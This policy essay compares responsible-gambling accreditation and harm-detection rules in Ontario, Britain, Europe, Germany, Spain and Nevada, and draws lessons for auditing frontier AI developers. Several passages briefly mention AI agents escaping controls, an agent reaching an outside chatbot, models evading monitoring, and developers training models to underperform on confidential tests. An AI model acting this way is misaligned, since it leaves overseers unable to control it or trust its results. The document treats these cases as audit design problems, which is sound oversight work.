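The site's score comes from nine standards, each with its own weight. The Responsible Gambling Council's *Standards & Criteria for iGaming* gives the total number of criteria under them as 48, but the published list contains 49.

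| Standard | Weight | Criteria listed | Example of a criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy, strategy and culture | 20% | 4 | Leaders make responsible gambling a priority |
| Employee training | 10% | 6 | All employees have mandatory training, with regular refreshers |
| Self-exclusion | 10% | 8 | Customers who have barred themselves receive no advertising |
| Assisting players | 20% | 6 | Systems identify and respond to players at risk |
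| Informed decision making | 15% | 5 | The site explains how games work |
| Marketing communications | 10% | 5 | Advertising does not reinforce misconceptions about gambling |
| Accounts and payment | 5% | 6 | A player cannot hold several accounts on one site |
| Site and product design | 5% | 5 | The operator reviews every new game for responsible gambling |
| Stakeholder engagement | 5% | 4 | The operator asks players for feedback |

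To pass, a site needs at least 70% overall and at least 50% on each standard. A site that scores 50% for assisting players earns 10 of the 20 points available there, so it needs 60 of the remaining 80, an average of 75%. It can therefore pass with half marks in the area most relevant to Maria if it does reasonably well in areas such as policy, training and marketing.

Detecting high-risk behaviour carries even less weight. It is one of six criteria under assisting players, so if the six weigh equally, it is worth about 3.3 points out of 100. With equal weights, a site could score zero for detection and 60% on each of the other five criteria, and still reach 50% for the standard. If it averaged 75% on the other standards, it would gain accreditation.

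A real site would probably find this harder than it looks from the arithmetic. The criteria on policies and on recording interactions also relate to detection, and the RGC uses more detailed indicators that could be stricter. In Ontario, a site with no detection system would also break the regulator's rules, because AGCO's *Responsible Gambling* standards require a mechanism to monitor players' behaviour for signs of harm. Still, any scheme that adds up scores lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. The 50% floor limits this, but it applies only to each standard as a whole.

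The wording of the detection criterion is also a problem, because it covers only whether "systems are in place" to identify and respond to players at risk. One casino's software might flag Maria on the night she deposits £340, and another's might flag her only after she has lost £5,000, yet both casinos have a system in place. The RGC's technical assessment and interviews might reveal the difference, but the published criterion does not specify how early a system must flag a player.

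The public learns little about how accredited sites differ. Canadian Gaming Business reports that operators decide whether to share their scores, so a site that barely passed with 70% can display the same accreditation as one that scored 95%.

What to assess depends partly on the scheme's purpose. The Responsible Gambling Council's *About RG Check* describes a collaborative process that helps operators improve, and lists increasing public confidence among its goals. These aims can conflict, because an operator may be more open about its failings if the results stay private, but customers can't tell how much confidence a site deserves without seeing them. An accreditor of frontier AI developers would face the same conflict, and publishing some of its findings could also help an attacker.

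### Accreditation before or after launch

RG Check accreditation in Ontario can come after launch, unlike a British test house's report on a game. According to Gowling WLG's *Alberta iGaming requires RG Check and ad controls* (2026), a site has two years from the date of its operating agreement to gain accreditation, which it must then keep for the rest of the agreement. An operator that signed in April 2022 could have taken bets without accreditation until April 2024.

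The delay leaves customers with an unaccredited site for up to two years, but it gives assessors a working process to examine. Before launch, a player-protection process is mostly plans, and there are no players to survey or notes of staff calls to read. Operators can still apply early. Canadian Gaming Business' *RG Check made a requirement for Ontario iGaming operators* describes how Rush Street Interactive, a US company, obtained accreditation more than two years before Ontario's deadline, for sites it already ran elsewhere.

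Alberta announced in February 2026 that it would also require RG Check. Operators need a separate Alberta accreditation, but the RGC will recognise existing ones to reduce the cost. The responsible minister, Dale Nally, said he did not yet know how long operators would have to complete it (Canadian Gaming Business, *Alberta follows Ontario by making RG Check mandatory for iGaming*). The market opened on 13 July with 22 registered sites (Government of Alberta, *Alberta’s regulated online iGaming market launches*, 2026). *Alberta iGaming Market Launches With 50 Registered Operators* (Keast, 2026), published the day before, described accreditation as mandatory from the first day. That could mean that every site had to be accredited by then, or only that every site had to seek accreditation, and the public statements do not make clear which.

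Alberta's rules on information security offer a clearer model. Gowling WLG explains that an operator needs a SOC 2 Type 1 report when it goes live and, within two years, either a Type 2 report, ISO 27001 certification or an approved equivalent. SOC 2 is a standard report by an outside accountant on a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

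The same sequence would suit a frontier developer that has just become subject to an audit law. In the first year, an auditor could check that the company has a sound procedure for release reviews, with named people who have the authority to stop a release. A year later, the auditor could read the records of every review and see whether anyone had used that authority. The first year is more dangerous than in gambling, however, because a company might train and release several models before the auditor had any operating record to examine. Legislators might reasonably require the check of the procedure's design before the next major release, and leave only the check of its operation until later.

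### Evidence that accreditation reduces harm

No independent evaluation appears to have tested whether RG Check accreditation reduces gambling harm. The available data are accreditation scores from 75 casinos in the programme between 2012 and April 2019. Average scores rose at the first reaccreditation, largely because weaker venues caught up, but did not rise significantly at the second. Casinos with low scores may therefore have improved their programmes to keep their accreditation. But the scores measure how well a venue meets the RGC's standards, and a venue could raise its score without reducing any customer's losses.

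For *Best Practice Made Better*, the Responsible Gambling Council (RGC) interviewed ten specialists in research, treatment, regulation and law. A recurring theme was that key standards should require operators to measure their impact. After more than a decade of accrediting operators, the RGC wrote that best practices for risk detection and intervention, the part of the process that matters most to someone like Maria, were "still taking shape." It called for standards tied to measures of effectiveness and said it would reweight and restructure the indicators it scores.

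The RGC defends acting on incomplete evidence as a precaution. It does not treat a lack of evidence of harm as proof that there is none, and it will not postpone a decision for lack of certainty where the harm could be serious or irreversible. This is a good reason to set standards before the evidence is complete, but it does not justify telling the public that an accredited site is safer, which is a factual claim that someone would have to test.

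Ontario is well placed to test it. iGaming Ontario has full access to operators' gaming data, and sites could gain accreditation at different points within their two years. Researchers could compare how signs of risk, such as repeated late-night deposits, changed at newly accredited sites and at sites still waiting. They would need to account for operators' choice of when to apply, because those that applied early may already have been more careful. AI legislators could make a similar study possible by randomly staggering the first audits, although with so few frontier developers it could detect only very large effects.

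Other accreditation schemes also concentrate on operators' processes. GamCare, a British charity that supports people affected by gambling, has run a Safer Gambling Standard for operators. The World Lottery Association, a trade body for state-authorised lotteries, certifies its members' programmes at four levels, so a lottery can get credit for progress that a single pass mark would not show. The Responsible Gambling Council's *Program Assessments* include help in preparing for the association's certification and for the council's own RG Check, which raises a question about the council's independence.

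A voluntary scheme is weak because a company that expects to fail can stay out. Companies that support one may also be trying to influence regulation. *Reproducing responsible gambling through codes of conduct* traces voluntary codes in online gambling from the early 1990s and argues that trade associations used them at opportune moments to shape regulation and promote their own view of how it should treat risk. A code of conduct is different from accreditation by an outside body, but frontier developers could have the same motive for offering legislators a voluntary standard. Who wrote the standard, and whether it is stricter than the companies' current practice, would be better guides to its value than the number of companies that sign.

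### Assessing a product, a process or a result

An outsider can test a product, examine the process behind it, or measure what happens to people as a result. The table gives an example of each.

| What the outsider assesses | At Maria's casino | At a frontier developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product | Does this version of the slot game pay back 95%? | Can this version of the model help someone make a biological weapon, and do its safeguards prevent it? |
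| Process | Does the casino watch for signs of harm, act on them and check whether its action worked? | Does the company test its models properly, monitor them and act on what it finds? |
| Result | Do at-risk customers lose less money after the casino contacts them? | How often do models cause harm or escape their controls, and how quickly do staff respond? |

Product tests are the easiest to repeat. Two laboratories that examine the same game should reach the same finding, and a regulator can require a satisfactory finding before release. A few of a frontier developer's claims are almost as easy to check. For example, an assessor could order a halt without warning and time it to check OpenAI's 35-second figure for stopping a model's output. Dangerous capabilities are harder to assess, because if a model fails a test of biological knowledge, it may be harmless, or the testers may have asked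 the wrong questions or given it poor tools.

A review of the process, unlike a test of one version, can remain useful when the company replaces the model, as long as the process stays the same. It also covers matters that no test of a model can, such as whether leaders overrule their safety advisers before a launch. An assessor can review a process even when nobody knows the right answer to the underlying question, as is usual with both gambling harm and AI risk. But RG Check shows how easily such a review can give credit for having a system, with little attention to how well it works. An assessor who only reads the company's documents may also end up grading how well they are written.

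The public cares about results, and results are harder to improve with paperwork. A casino records the deposits, losses and limits of thousands of customers every day. Customers can also report some results themselves. Gamstop (2024), which lets people in Britain bar themselves from online gambling, published findings from an evaluation by the research company Ipsos. Respondents reported that gambling did significantly less damage to their relationships, finances and health after they registered. Such reports alone cannot establish how much of the improvement was due to Gamstop, because people tend to register when things are at their worst and some would have recovered anyway. But the reports do at least address the question that RG Check's scores leave open.

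Results come too late and too rarely to be useful for assessing the risk of AI catastrophes, so a developer's clean record is very weak evidence that its catastrophic risk is low. Suppose that every year carries the same independent probability *p* of a catastrophe, so that the chance of seeing none in *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Three years without a catastrophe would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an annual risk as high as 63%, because 0.37 cubed is about 0.05. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, during which the technology would have to stay the same.

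Smaller failures are more common, and an assessor can learn more from them. For example, OpenAI's account of the agent that reached an outside chatbot includes how long the company took to detect the problem, begin a review and stop the job. An assessor could collect these times for every incident and see whether they get shorter.

Counting incidents would be less helpful. A company with good monitoring will find more of them, so an accreditor that rewarded low numbers would favour the company that monitored least. Similarly, a casino may flag many customers because more of them are in trouble or because its software is better.

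Assessors can partly avoid this problem by staging incidents. One could open a casino account, imitate Maria's pattern of play and see when the casino calls. Another could arrange for a harmless imitation of a rule-breaking agent to run inside a developer's systems without telling the monitoring staff. Both exercises test a process by measuring its result, and the assessor knows how many cases there were to catch. The company would have to agree to them or be legally required to allow them, and a staged case may be easier to spot than a real one.

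The Gambling Commission's criteria are a sensible way to divide an auditor's limited time at a frontier developer. A state official with a checklist could confirm that a company's published safety framework covers the ten subjects required in Illinois. The auditor is more useful for checking what outsiders cannot see, such as whether the company ran its tests under the conditions it described, which systems its monitoring does not cover, and what happened when staff objected to a release.

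The British table also shows the risk of giving too much weight to whether a means of checking already exists. Britain has thorough outside testing of random number generators, which laboratories know how to test, but its testing strategy includes none for the software that decides whether anyone phones Maria. An AI scheme that chose its subjects the same way could audit information security very well, because standards for it already exist, and leave release decisions and monitoring to the companies. Legislators would do better to include those two subjects in the first round of audits, even if the early methods are crude, and to require a separate pass on each, so that a developer cannot make up for poor monitoring with good training and a well-written policy.

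## Writing the standard

An assessor examining a casino's monitoring software has to know what would count as a failure. RG Check's detection criterion, that "systems are in place", gives little help. A fuller standard would specify which behaviour the software must examine, how much of it should raise a flag (the threshold), and what the casino must then do. European rules differ in how much of this they leave to the operator, but most let the operator set the threshold.

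Every threshold produces mistakes. Suppose that a casino has 100,000 customers and that gambling is harming 2,000 of them. With a low threshold, its software might flag 1,600 of the 2,000, along with 9,800 customers who are fine. With a high threshold, it might flag 800 of the 2,000 and only 980 others. The low threshold finds 800 more people who are being harmed but raises 8,820 more false alarms, or about 11 for each extra person found. Someone has to decide whether reaching one more person who is being harmed justifies 11 unwelcome phone calls, and that is a value judgment rather than a statistical one.

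The casino has a financial interest in the answer. It pays for the calls, and it loses business when it restricts customers unnecessarily. The customers it misses keep gambling, and some of them will be among its most profitable.

### Britain: the operator defines a strong indicator

The British rule is Social Responsibility Code Provision 3.4.3, which the Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction* gives in full. Most of its 14 paragraphs took effect in September 2022. Operators must use seven types of indicator: customer spend, patterns of spend, time spent gambling, gambling behaviour, contact from the customer, use of gambling management tools, and account indicators. An operator that contracts out part of its gambling business remains responsible for monitoring all seven.

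Maria's bad week in May matches at least five items on the list. But the list contains no numerical thresholds, so one casino could treat four deposits in a night as a serious warning while another treats them as normal.

The code is more specific about the response. Operators must match their action to the number and level of indicators, do more when an earlier step has not worked, and go straight to strong action where appropriate. When a customer shows "strong indicators of harm", the operator must stop marketing to them and start an automated response, as Maria's casino did. Suitable automated steps in the Gambling Commission's guidance include an immediate block on gambling or deposits.

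However, the code leaves strong indicators to be "defined within the licensee's processes", so the operator decides when its own strictest duties apply. A casino that counted only losses of £10,000 in a month as a strong indicator would rarely have to block anyone.

The rest of the code limits this freedom. The whole system must be effective and minimise the risk of harm. Operators must also take all reasonable steps to evaluate their approach, for example through trials, and be able to show the Commission the results. The Commission could use these provisions to argue that a £10,000 definition is too lax, but it would have to argue about what "effective" means, probably after customers had already lost the money.

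The code and the guidance also differ on human review. The code requires the operator to manually review how the automated process worked "in each individual customer's case". The guidance requires a substantive review only if the customer contests a decision that software alone made and that significantly affects them. If Maria's casino caps her deposits and she doesn't object, an assessor using the code would expect a record of a review, while one using the guidance might accept a brief check. A standard for AI developers could easily have the same problem if a statute required a person to review every alert from monitoring software and later guidance narrowed the duty to disputed alerts.

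### What a minimum number of contacts can detect

The code's only quantitative check is a minimum number of customer interactions, which depends on the problem gambling rate the Commission publishes for each activity. If the rate were 2%, a casino with 100,000 customers would need at least 2,000 interactions.

Any of the casinos in the table below would pass. The figures assume that gambling is harming exactly 2,000 customers at each one.

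| How the casino makes its 2,000 contacts | Harmed customers it reaches |
| --- | --- |
| It picks 2,000 customers at random | About 40 |
| It contacts the same 500 customers four times each | At most 500 |
| It uses software that is right about half the time | About 1,000 |
| It uses perfect software | 2,000 |

The check also doesn't account for timing, since an early call and a very late one each count as one interaction. The code does not specify the period over which operators should count interactions, and the choice of period could change the total severalfold. The code also states that the minimum isn't meant to dictate the outcome of an interaction.

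A casino with unusually vulnerable customers faces an easier test than it should, because the published rate is for the activity, not the operator. If gambling were harming 5% of its 100,000 customers, the minimum would still be 2,000 interactions, and at least 3,000 of the 5,000 harmed customers could go without any contact.

The minimum is still useful for exposing a casino that does almost nothing. A casino that contacted 50 of its 100,000 customers would have to explain why it contacted so few. Requiring a number of safety tests for each AI model would similarly expose a company that hardly tests its models, but it would reveal little about whether another company's tests were any good.

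### A European list of markers without thresholds

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) approved a common list of markers of harm, EN 18144, *Online gambling* (2025), in October 2025. CEN's members, the national standards bodies of most European countries (including the United Kingdom), had until May 2026 to adopt it as a national standard. Operators do not have to follow it unless a regulator makes it compulsory, and the text calls it "a voluntary tool" for regulators.

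EN 18144 has nine markers:

- the volume of stakes
- the speed of play
- depositing behaviour
- cancelled withdrawals, where a player asks to take money out and then reverses the request
- contact that the player starts
- time spent gambling
- the gambling products the player uses
- the use of responsible gambling tools, such as deposit limits
- losses

Much of this overlaps with the British list, but EN 18144 is more precise about measurement. Under one of its two methods of measuring a gambling session, a gap of five minutes without a bet separates one session from the next. If Maria bets from midnight until one, takes ten minutes to make tea, and then bets until four, a casino using this method would record one session of an hour and another of two hours and 50 minutes. Another casino might count the whole night as a single session of four hours. Without a shared definition, an assessor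 comparing the two casinos' longest sessions would find a difference caused only by how they count.

The standard also calls for comparing each player with other players and with their own past. A wealthy customer who deposits £5,000 every month stands out from other players but not from their own record. Maria's £340 might look unremarkable among the casino's customers, and it is alarming only because she normally deposits £20.

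Operators must consider the markers together. An explicit formula should award points or do something similar. Machine-learning software must have access to all nine markers but need not give weight to each one.

*Online gambling* sets no thresholds and prescribes no interventions. It notes that any limit will "inevitably yield false positives", because some people are rich and others get a pay rise. Casinos still have to choose a threshold, and the risk of false positives is a good reason to choose it carefully. The differences between CEN members' gambling laws were a more practical obstacle, since a common threshold would have conflicted with some of those laws.

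An operator could apparently calculate all nine markers for Maria every night, never contact her, and still conform to the standard. According to its own text, adherence does not guarantee a good responsible gambling policy. The standard is mainly useful for holding operators to account later, because a company that has calculated the markers cannot claim that it never analysed the data.

### Germany: a scientific algorithm of the operator's choice

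Section 6i of Germany's 2021 gambling treaty requires most online operators to run, at their own expense, an automated system for early detection of players who may be at risk. The system must use algorithms, rest on scientific findings and analyse at least the data in the player's account. Each operator must update the system regularly and set out what it will do when the system identifies such a player. The treaty leaves the details to conditions in each operator's licence.

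Germany's states (Länder, 2024) found in their interim evaluation that by November 2023 the authorities had not yet written these conditions in any general form. Operators' plans mostly listed sound, scientifically supported indicators, but operators were largely free to decide which behaviour counted as problematic, how often to check for it, what to do about it and when. The requirement for a scientific basis had therefore improved the list of indicators but done little to settle the thresholds.

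The states concluded that most operators' systems had room for improvement. They warned that without more detailed and uniform rules, the monitoring might start too late to protect players effectively. Their expert advisory board said there was no reliable practical evidence yet about how well the systems worked. The board wanted the regulator to write binding requirements, and suggested that the software also monitor cancelled withdrawals and contact with customer service, both of which EN 18144 later included.

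German operators also appear to seldom take the strongest action, which is to ban a player. In November 2023 the national register held 238,069 bans, covering both gambling halls and online gambling. Someone other than the player initiated only 9,331 of these (3.9%), and operators were responsible for only some of those. The advisory board suspected that the industry was hardly fulfilling its duty to intervene. But a ban is a drastic step, and operators may have made many phone calls and set many temporary limits that the register does not record.

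Lack of expertise doesn't fully explain the missing conditions. According to the Länder, the regulator had already written its own markers of harm, with specific numbers and time windows, for deciding whether to raise a customer's deposit limit. It also planned to use operators' data to see how their systems worked and then write quality requirements for those systems. But operators' connections to the system that would supply the data were late, and the regulator expected the detailed conditions to take some time. The Länder's full evaluation is due on 31 December 2026.

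Illinois has left a similar gap in the standards for its AI auditors. Germany's experience suggests that legislators who leave such details for later should also name the body that will write them and give it a deadline.

### Spain: the regulator builds the model

Spain has gone furthest towards taking the choice of criteria and thresholds away from operators. Spanish operators currently use their own, and the regulator, the Directorate General for the Regulation of Gambling (DGOJ), found that these varied widely. DLA Piper's *Spanish Gambling Regulator works on a standardized mechanism* (2025) explains that a player's protection therefore depends heavily on which site they use. The DGOJ wants every nationally licensed online operator to run the same model.

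The legal basis is Royal Decree 176/2023. An agreement in the official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2023), describes planned research that would apply supervised analysis, in which software is trained on cases with known answers, to the gambling records operators collect. The DGOJ obtained the records of 506 people with a clinical diagnosis of gambling disorder, according to Soloazar's *Gaming in Spain 2025* (2025), a report of a speech by the regulator's head, Mikel Arana. The model looks for players whose behaviour resembles theirs, such as people who bar themselves and then relapse, or who sharply increase their deposits.

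The 2025 draft used a method called XGBoost and more than 60 variables, as described in SBC News' *DGOJ advances AI Gambling Risks Project on unclear timeline* (2025). XGBoost builds many small decision trees in sequence and fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left. Each tree adds or subtracts a number according to the player's data. A formula then converts the total, *s*, into a score between 0 and 1:

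*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

In a much simplified version with invented numbers, Maria's four deposits in one night might add 1.2 to her total and the removal of her deposit limit might add 0.9. Her weeks of steady £20 deposits might subtract 0.6, leaving a total of 1.5 and a score of about 0.82. A cut-off of 0.8 would flag her, but 0.9 would not. Someone therefore has to choose the cut-off even when the model is sophisticated, and in Spain that would be the regulator.

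A flag would require the operator to contact the player, stop promotions and end any VIP treatment, but it would not close the player's account. The DGOJ (2026) also mentions limits on certain payment methods. Operators could add their own tools to the state model, according to Vixio's *Spanish Lawmakers Push To Renew Ad Ban, Amp Pressure On Suppliers*.

The model has taken longer than planned. In June 2025 Arana expected operators to be using it by early 2026. DGOJ's *Anuncio de la Dirección General de Ordenación del Juego* (2025) opened the formal procedure that August and set a three-month deadline for a decision. Nearly a year after that deadline, the regulator was consulting again. Tupikova (2026), in *Spain Reopens Consultation on the 48-Variable Algorithm*, reported that the second consultation followed a data protection review. The number of variables fell from 81 in Arana's speech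 to more than 60 in the 2025 draft and 48 in the new version.

Under the latest proposal, operators would run the test in the first seven days of each month, on the previous 183 days of play. The consultation was due to close on 22 October 2026 (Evans, 2026, *DGOJ moves to end operator-by-operator gambling risk detection under new consultation*). An operator could comply by running the test on 1 May and again 37 days later, on 7 June. If Maria's first bad night had been on 8 May, she could have had her £900 weekend before the next test. A site that relied only on the state model could therefore react more slowly than her British casino did.

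The published evidence for the model is thin. Arana put its accuracy at more than 80%, but that figure does not show how many of the errors were missed players and how many were false alarms. The DGOJ, which built the model, estimates that it could raise detection rates by ten percentage points, according to Focus Gaming News' *Spanish gambling reforms put to public consultation*. Evans reports that respondents to the first consultation raised concerns about accuracy as well as cost.

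A model trained on people with a diagnosis may also miss those whose problems are recent. People with a diagnosis have usually come into contact with a clinic or a support group, often after years of gambling, and someone like Maria, two months into her trouble, may not resemble them yet.

The table compares the rules by who makes each decision.

| Rule | Who chooses the signs? | Who sets the threshold? | Who chooses the response? |
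| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British code | The regulator lists seven types, and the operator picks indicators within them | The operator | The operator, with some compulsory steps |
| EN 18144 | CEN lists nine markers, and the operator may add more | The operator, unless a regulator does | The operator, unless a regulator does |
| German treaty, as of November 2023 | The operator, from scientific findings | The operator | The operator |
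| Spanish proposal | The regulator | The regulator | The decree requires certain measures |

### Who should set the threshold?

Operators know their games and customers best. Fifty bets in ten minutes mean something different on a slot machine than at a poker table, and a regulator's model may handle the difference badly. An operator can also correct a poor threshold within days. The DGOJ has spent more than three years on its model since the decree and would presumably need another formal procedure for any major change.

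A regulator's mistake also affects every licensed site, whereas a single casino's mistake affects only its own customers. Germany's treaty limits a player's deposits to €1,000 a month across all operators, with exceptions for people who can afford more. The states' advisory board cited research suggesting that this limit is much too high, because people with gambling disorders stake far less than that on average. Changing the limit requires agreement between governments.

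Specific numbers also give companies something to challenge in court. According to the Länder (Germany's federal states), many German betting companies sued over the licence conditions on deposit limits and began complying only between July 2022 and May 2023. A vague duty might have led to fewer lawsuits, though perhaps only because it would have required less of the companies.

A common official model could help Spanish operators in court. According to DLA Piper, an operator that suspends a customer's account for risky behaviour may have to persuade a judge that its own criteria justified the decision. With an official model, it could point to the regulator's resolution. This might encourage cautious companies to act sooner, but it might also discourage them from acting on their own software's warnings when the official model had not flagged the customer.

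The main argument against letting companies set their own thresholds is that they have a conflict of interest. According to Soloazar, Arana said that the vast majority of Spanish operators had ignored their existing obligations and acted only when it was cheap or the law forced them to. Arana was promoting his own agency's solution and gave no figures. But the German evaluators, who had no competing model to promote, also found that most operators that were free to choose their threshold had systems that needed work.

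Thresholds that companies set themselves also make audits less informative, for the same reason that an undemanding safety framework does in Illinois. Two casinos could both receive clean reports even if one contacts customers after they lose £500 and the other after they lose £10,000. The public could not tell them apart unless the reports included the thresholds.

Most of the arguments for company control concern the design of the software, and they are weaker against a minimum level of protection. A regulator could, for instance, require operators to call anyone who loses a certain amount in a month and has also removed a deposit limit, and let them use whatever software they like to find other customers at risk. The minimum would need regular review, and it would miss people who lose less than that amount and still can't pay their rent. But it would stop a casino from defining its duty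 so narrowly that it never has to act.

A regulator could also compare thresholds without setting them. It could assemble a confidential set of account histories, some from people with a diagnosis and some from ordinary players, and have every operator run its own software on them. Each operator would report how many people in each group it flagged at the threshold it uses in practice. The DGOJ already holds some of the necessary records, but using them this way would probably require new consent and another data protection review.

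But whoever sets the threshold, each operator sees only the gambling a customer does with it. Maria could lose £400 at each of five casinos and stay below the threshold at all of them. The Länder acknowledge that Germany's early-detection duty has this weakness, because each system covers only one operator. In Spain, a separate draft decree would address excessive deposits by people with several accounts, according to Chambers' *Gaming Law 2025* (2025).

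### Capability thresholds at AI developers

Frontier developers' safety frameworks resemble the British code's treatment of strong indicators. OpenAI, for example, defines its High and Critical thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. Under the Illinois act, a company that sets a higher threshold will also have fewer commitments it could breach.

Developers do not always act on the incentive to avoid costs by rating their models lower. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, which committed it to stronger and presumably expensive safeguards. A company that wanted only to avoid costs could have found reasons for a lower rating. But outsiders still cannot tell how many earlier models would have needed such safeguards under a stricter definition. METR also found that each developer's policy is unique, so it is hard to tell whether one company's High is equivalent to another's Critical.

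A shared list of measurements like EN 18144 would make companies' test results easier to compare. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt. If a company gives it 100 attempts and counts any success, the chance of success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The model would then exceed a 50% threshold at that company but not at one that allows a single attempt. A standard could specify the number of attempts, the tools available to the model and whether its safeguards are switched off, just as EN 18144 specifies when a gambling session ends.

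The Spanish approach would be harder to copy. The DGOJ had data on 506 people whose gambling had demonstrably become a problem. There is no comparable set of AI catastrophes, so nobody can train software to recognise the models that will cause one. A capability threshold has to rest on an argument about what people, or the model itself, could do with that capability. Experts can disagree about such an argument for years, and experience may never settle it.

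A government could still write a common test. For example, the test could measure how much better untrained people plan a laboratory procedure with a model than similar people do with only a search engine. The government would have to keep the questions confidential, because a developer could otherwise train its next model to do badly on them. Someone would still have to decide how large an improvement is too dangerous.

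Leaving the choice of threshold to the company is harder to justify in AI than in gambling. When a casino sets its threshold too high, most of the harm falls on its customers and their families, but if a developer sets too high a threshold for help with biological weapons, the victims may never have used its product and have no say in how much risk it exposes them to. This is a strong reason for public authorities to set at least a minimum standard for the most dangerous capabilities.

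The first standard would probably have to be crude. A legislature could require developers to treat a model as dangerous if it passes a named test, unless an independent reviewer accepts written evidence that the result is misleading. Developers could still set stricter thresholds and cover other dangers. Like any threshold, the rule would produce false alarms, and these would delay some harmless models. But a developer would have to persuade someone outside the company before releasing a model that passed the test.

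## Choosing, approving and paying the assessors

A developer that must satisfy an outside assessor before releasing a model would prefer a lenient assessor. Gambling regulators face the same problem with test houses, which work for the companies whose products they examine. Britain's regulator vets the test houses but lets each company choose and pay the one it uses.

### How a test house gets approved

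A laboratory that wants to test online games for the British market first needs accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard on the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. In Britain, the national accreditation body, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), inspects laboratories against the standard. The Gambling Commission also accepts accreditation from recognised equivalents abroad. Because the standard applies to laboratories of every kind, the certificate must show that it covers the Commission's own requirements.

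After UKAS has established that the laboratory can do the work, the laboratory applies to the Gambling Commission, which looks mainly into who owns and runs it. The Commission asks who owns 10% or more of the company, where the company's money comes from, and whether its owners and senior staff have criminal records. The laboratory must be financially independent of operators and of laboratories outside its own group, and it cannot outsource testing beyond that group. Once on the approved list, it has five working days to report events such as a new major shareholder, a change of technical director or an investigation by another regulator.

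The scheme began in 2007, but the Gambling Commission did not decide to introduce a process for suspending or revoking a test house's approval until its *Test House framework development* (2020). In the same document, it said it was not assured that the various accreditation bodies applied consistent standards. The Commission developed a new framework with UKAS, and every existing test house had to reapply, according to its *Updated Test House Framework*. It dropped a proposal to accredit individual testers, which respondents had called burdensome.

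The public cannot read the new framework because it contains copyrighted text from ISO standards. Applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement to see it. A legislature that builds an AI audit scheme on privately owned standards should first secure the right to publish them, or outsiders won't know what auditors had to show to be approved.

The Isle of Man, a self-governing island that licenses online gambling, approves test laboratories more quickly. Approval typically takes about two weeks after the regulator accepts a complete application, according to the Isle of Man Gambling Supervision Commission's *Guidance Notes for the approval for Test Facility Accreditation* (2022). The regulator assesses the laboratory's suitability and independence, considers whether it has ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation, and asks which other gambling regulators have approved it. A year later, the regulator emails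 the laboratory to ask whether its name, address, contact details or accreditation have changed.

A small regulator can reasonably rely on the work of larger ones, as long as someone keeps examining the laboratories. In its 2026 reply to a freedom of information request, the Gambling Commission said it reviews test reports but does not replicate or verify the results. It analyses a test house's independence only at the application stage, although test houses must report later staff changes. After that stage, national accreditation bodies "may test independence".

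An AI evaluation group could in principle seek ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation too, but its certificate would have to specify particular tests that the inspectors could watch the group perform. That might work for timing how fast a developer can halt a model. It would be much harder for tests of dangerous capabilities, whose methods are unsettled and keep changing.

### Security auditors, whom operators choose

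Britain's Gambling Commission is much less strict about the auditors who examine operators' information security every year. It does not approve these firms, because many operators already have arrangements with suitable ones. Each operator must satisfy itself that its auditor is reputable, independent and qualified to test compliance with ISO/IEC 27001.

The regulator keeps some control over the choice of auditor through the audit report. The Gambling Commission's *Security audit advice* (2021, updated March 2026) requires each report to give the auditor's name and background, with enough detail to show independence and competence. The Commission may reject a report that lacks clear evidence. But only new operators must submit a report automatically, and only their first, so in later years the Commission may never learn who the auditor was.

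Illinois has chosen a similar arrangement for frontier developers' auditors, but the British justification doesn't apply there. Gambling operators could choose from an established profession that audits many kinds of company against a common standard, and frontier AI has no such profession or standard.

Legislators could usefully copy the British advice that a good security audit combines asking questions, gathering evidence and observing controls in operation, on site or remotely. Under that advice, talking to staff and reviewing documents by email is not enough. An Illinois audit based on files in a reading room might not meet that standard.

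### Could a certificate for AI management serve?

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an AI counterpart to ISO/IEC 27001. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks an organisation uses to manage its AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems. A body such as UKAS can therefore check the certifier, much as it checks a games laboratory, and a legislature would not have to design a way of approving auditors from scratch.

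The difficulty with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is that the standard applies to organisations of any kind, including a shop with a recommendation algorithm, and lets each one set its own criteria for acceptable risk. It has no threshold for how much help a model can give with biological weapons and no test for whether a model can evade monitoring.

The British security advice gives an example of the kind of fault such audits catch. A company says that a contractor securely destroyed an old hard disk but has no certificate to prove it, so the auditor records a minor non-conformity. An auditor working this way at a frontier developer would notice a missing safety test record, but might not notice that the test itself was useless.

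A first audit could use ISO/IEC 42001 for the part that checks whether the company has assigned responsibility for risks and corrects its mistakes. ISO/IEC 42006 could help Illinois partly define the "generally accepted auditing standards" it refers to. Neither standard would justify telling the public that a developer's safety process is adequate. If a law accepted an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in place of an audit, companies could replace scrutiny of their release decisions with a general review of their paperwork.

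### Nevada's private laboratories and its public one

Nevada makes manufacturers of gambling machines go through a private laboratory and then a public body. Under the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026), private laboratories must register with the Board, hold ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for most kinds of work, and have no financial interest in any manufacturer or operator. They may sell consulting services to manufacturers, but not advice that states or implies how to design a game. A recruit who worked for a manufacturer in the previous year must spend a year at the laboratory before testing any product they worked on for that manufacturer.

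The Board also supervises the testing. It approves a laboratory's test methods before use, visits the laboratory periodically, and has "immediate and unfettered access" to the premises at all times. The laboratory must certify under penalty of perjury that, to the best of its knowledge, the product complies. It must immediately report any customer's attempt to influence it improperly.

The manufacturer then submits the device to the Board's Technology Division, which confirms that the laboratory certified it properly. The division can also examine the device further, and the Board's chair may order a field test, in which a few machines run in a working casino. The manufacturer pays for all of this. According to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026), the Board in February charged $200 an hour to review a new device and required a deposit of at least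 $13,000, or 65 hours of work. A modification cost $1,800 per component for the first four hours and $200 an hour after that. The private laboratory and its customer agree on the laboratory's fee themselves.

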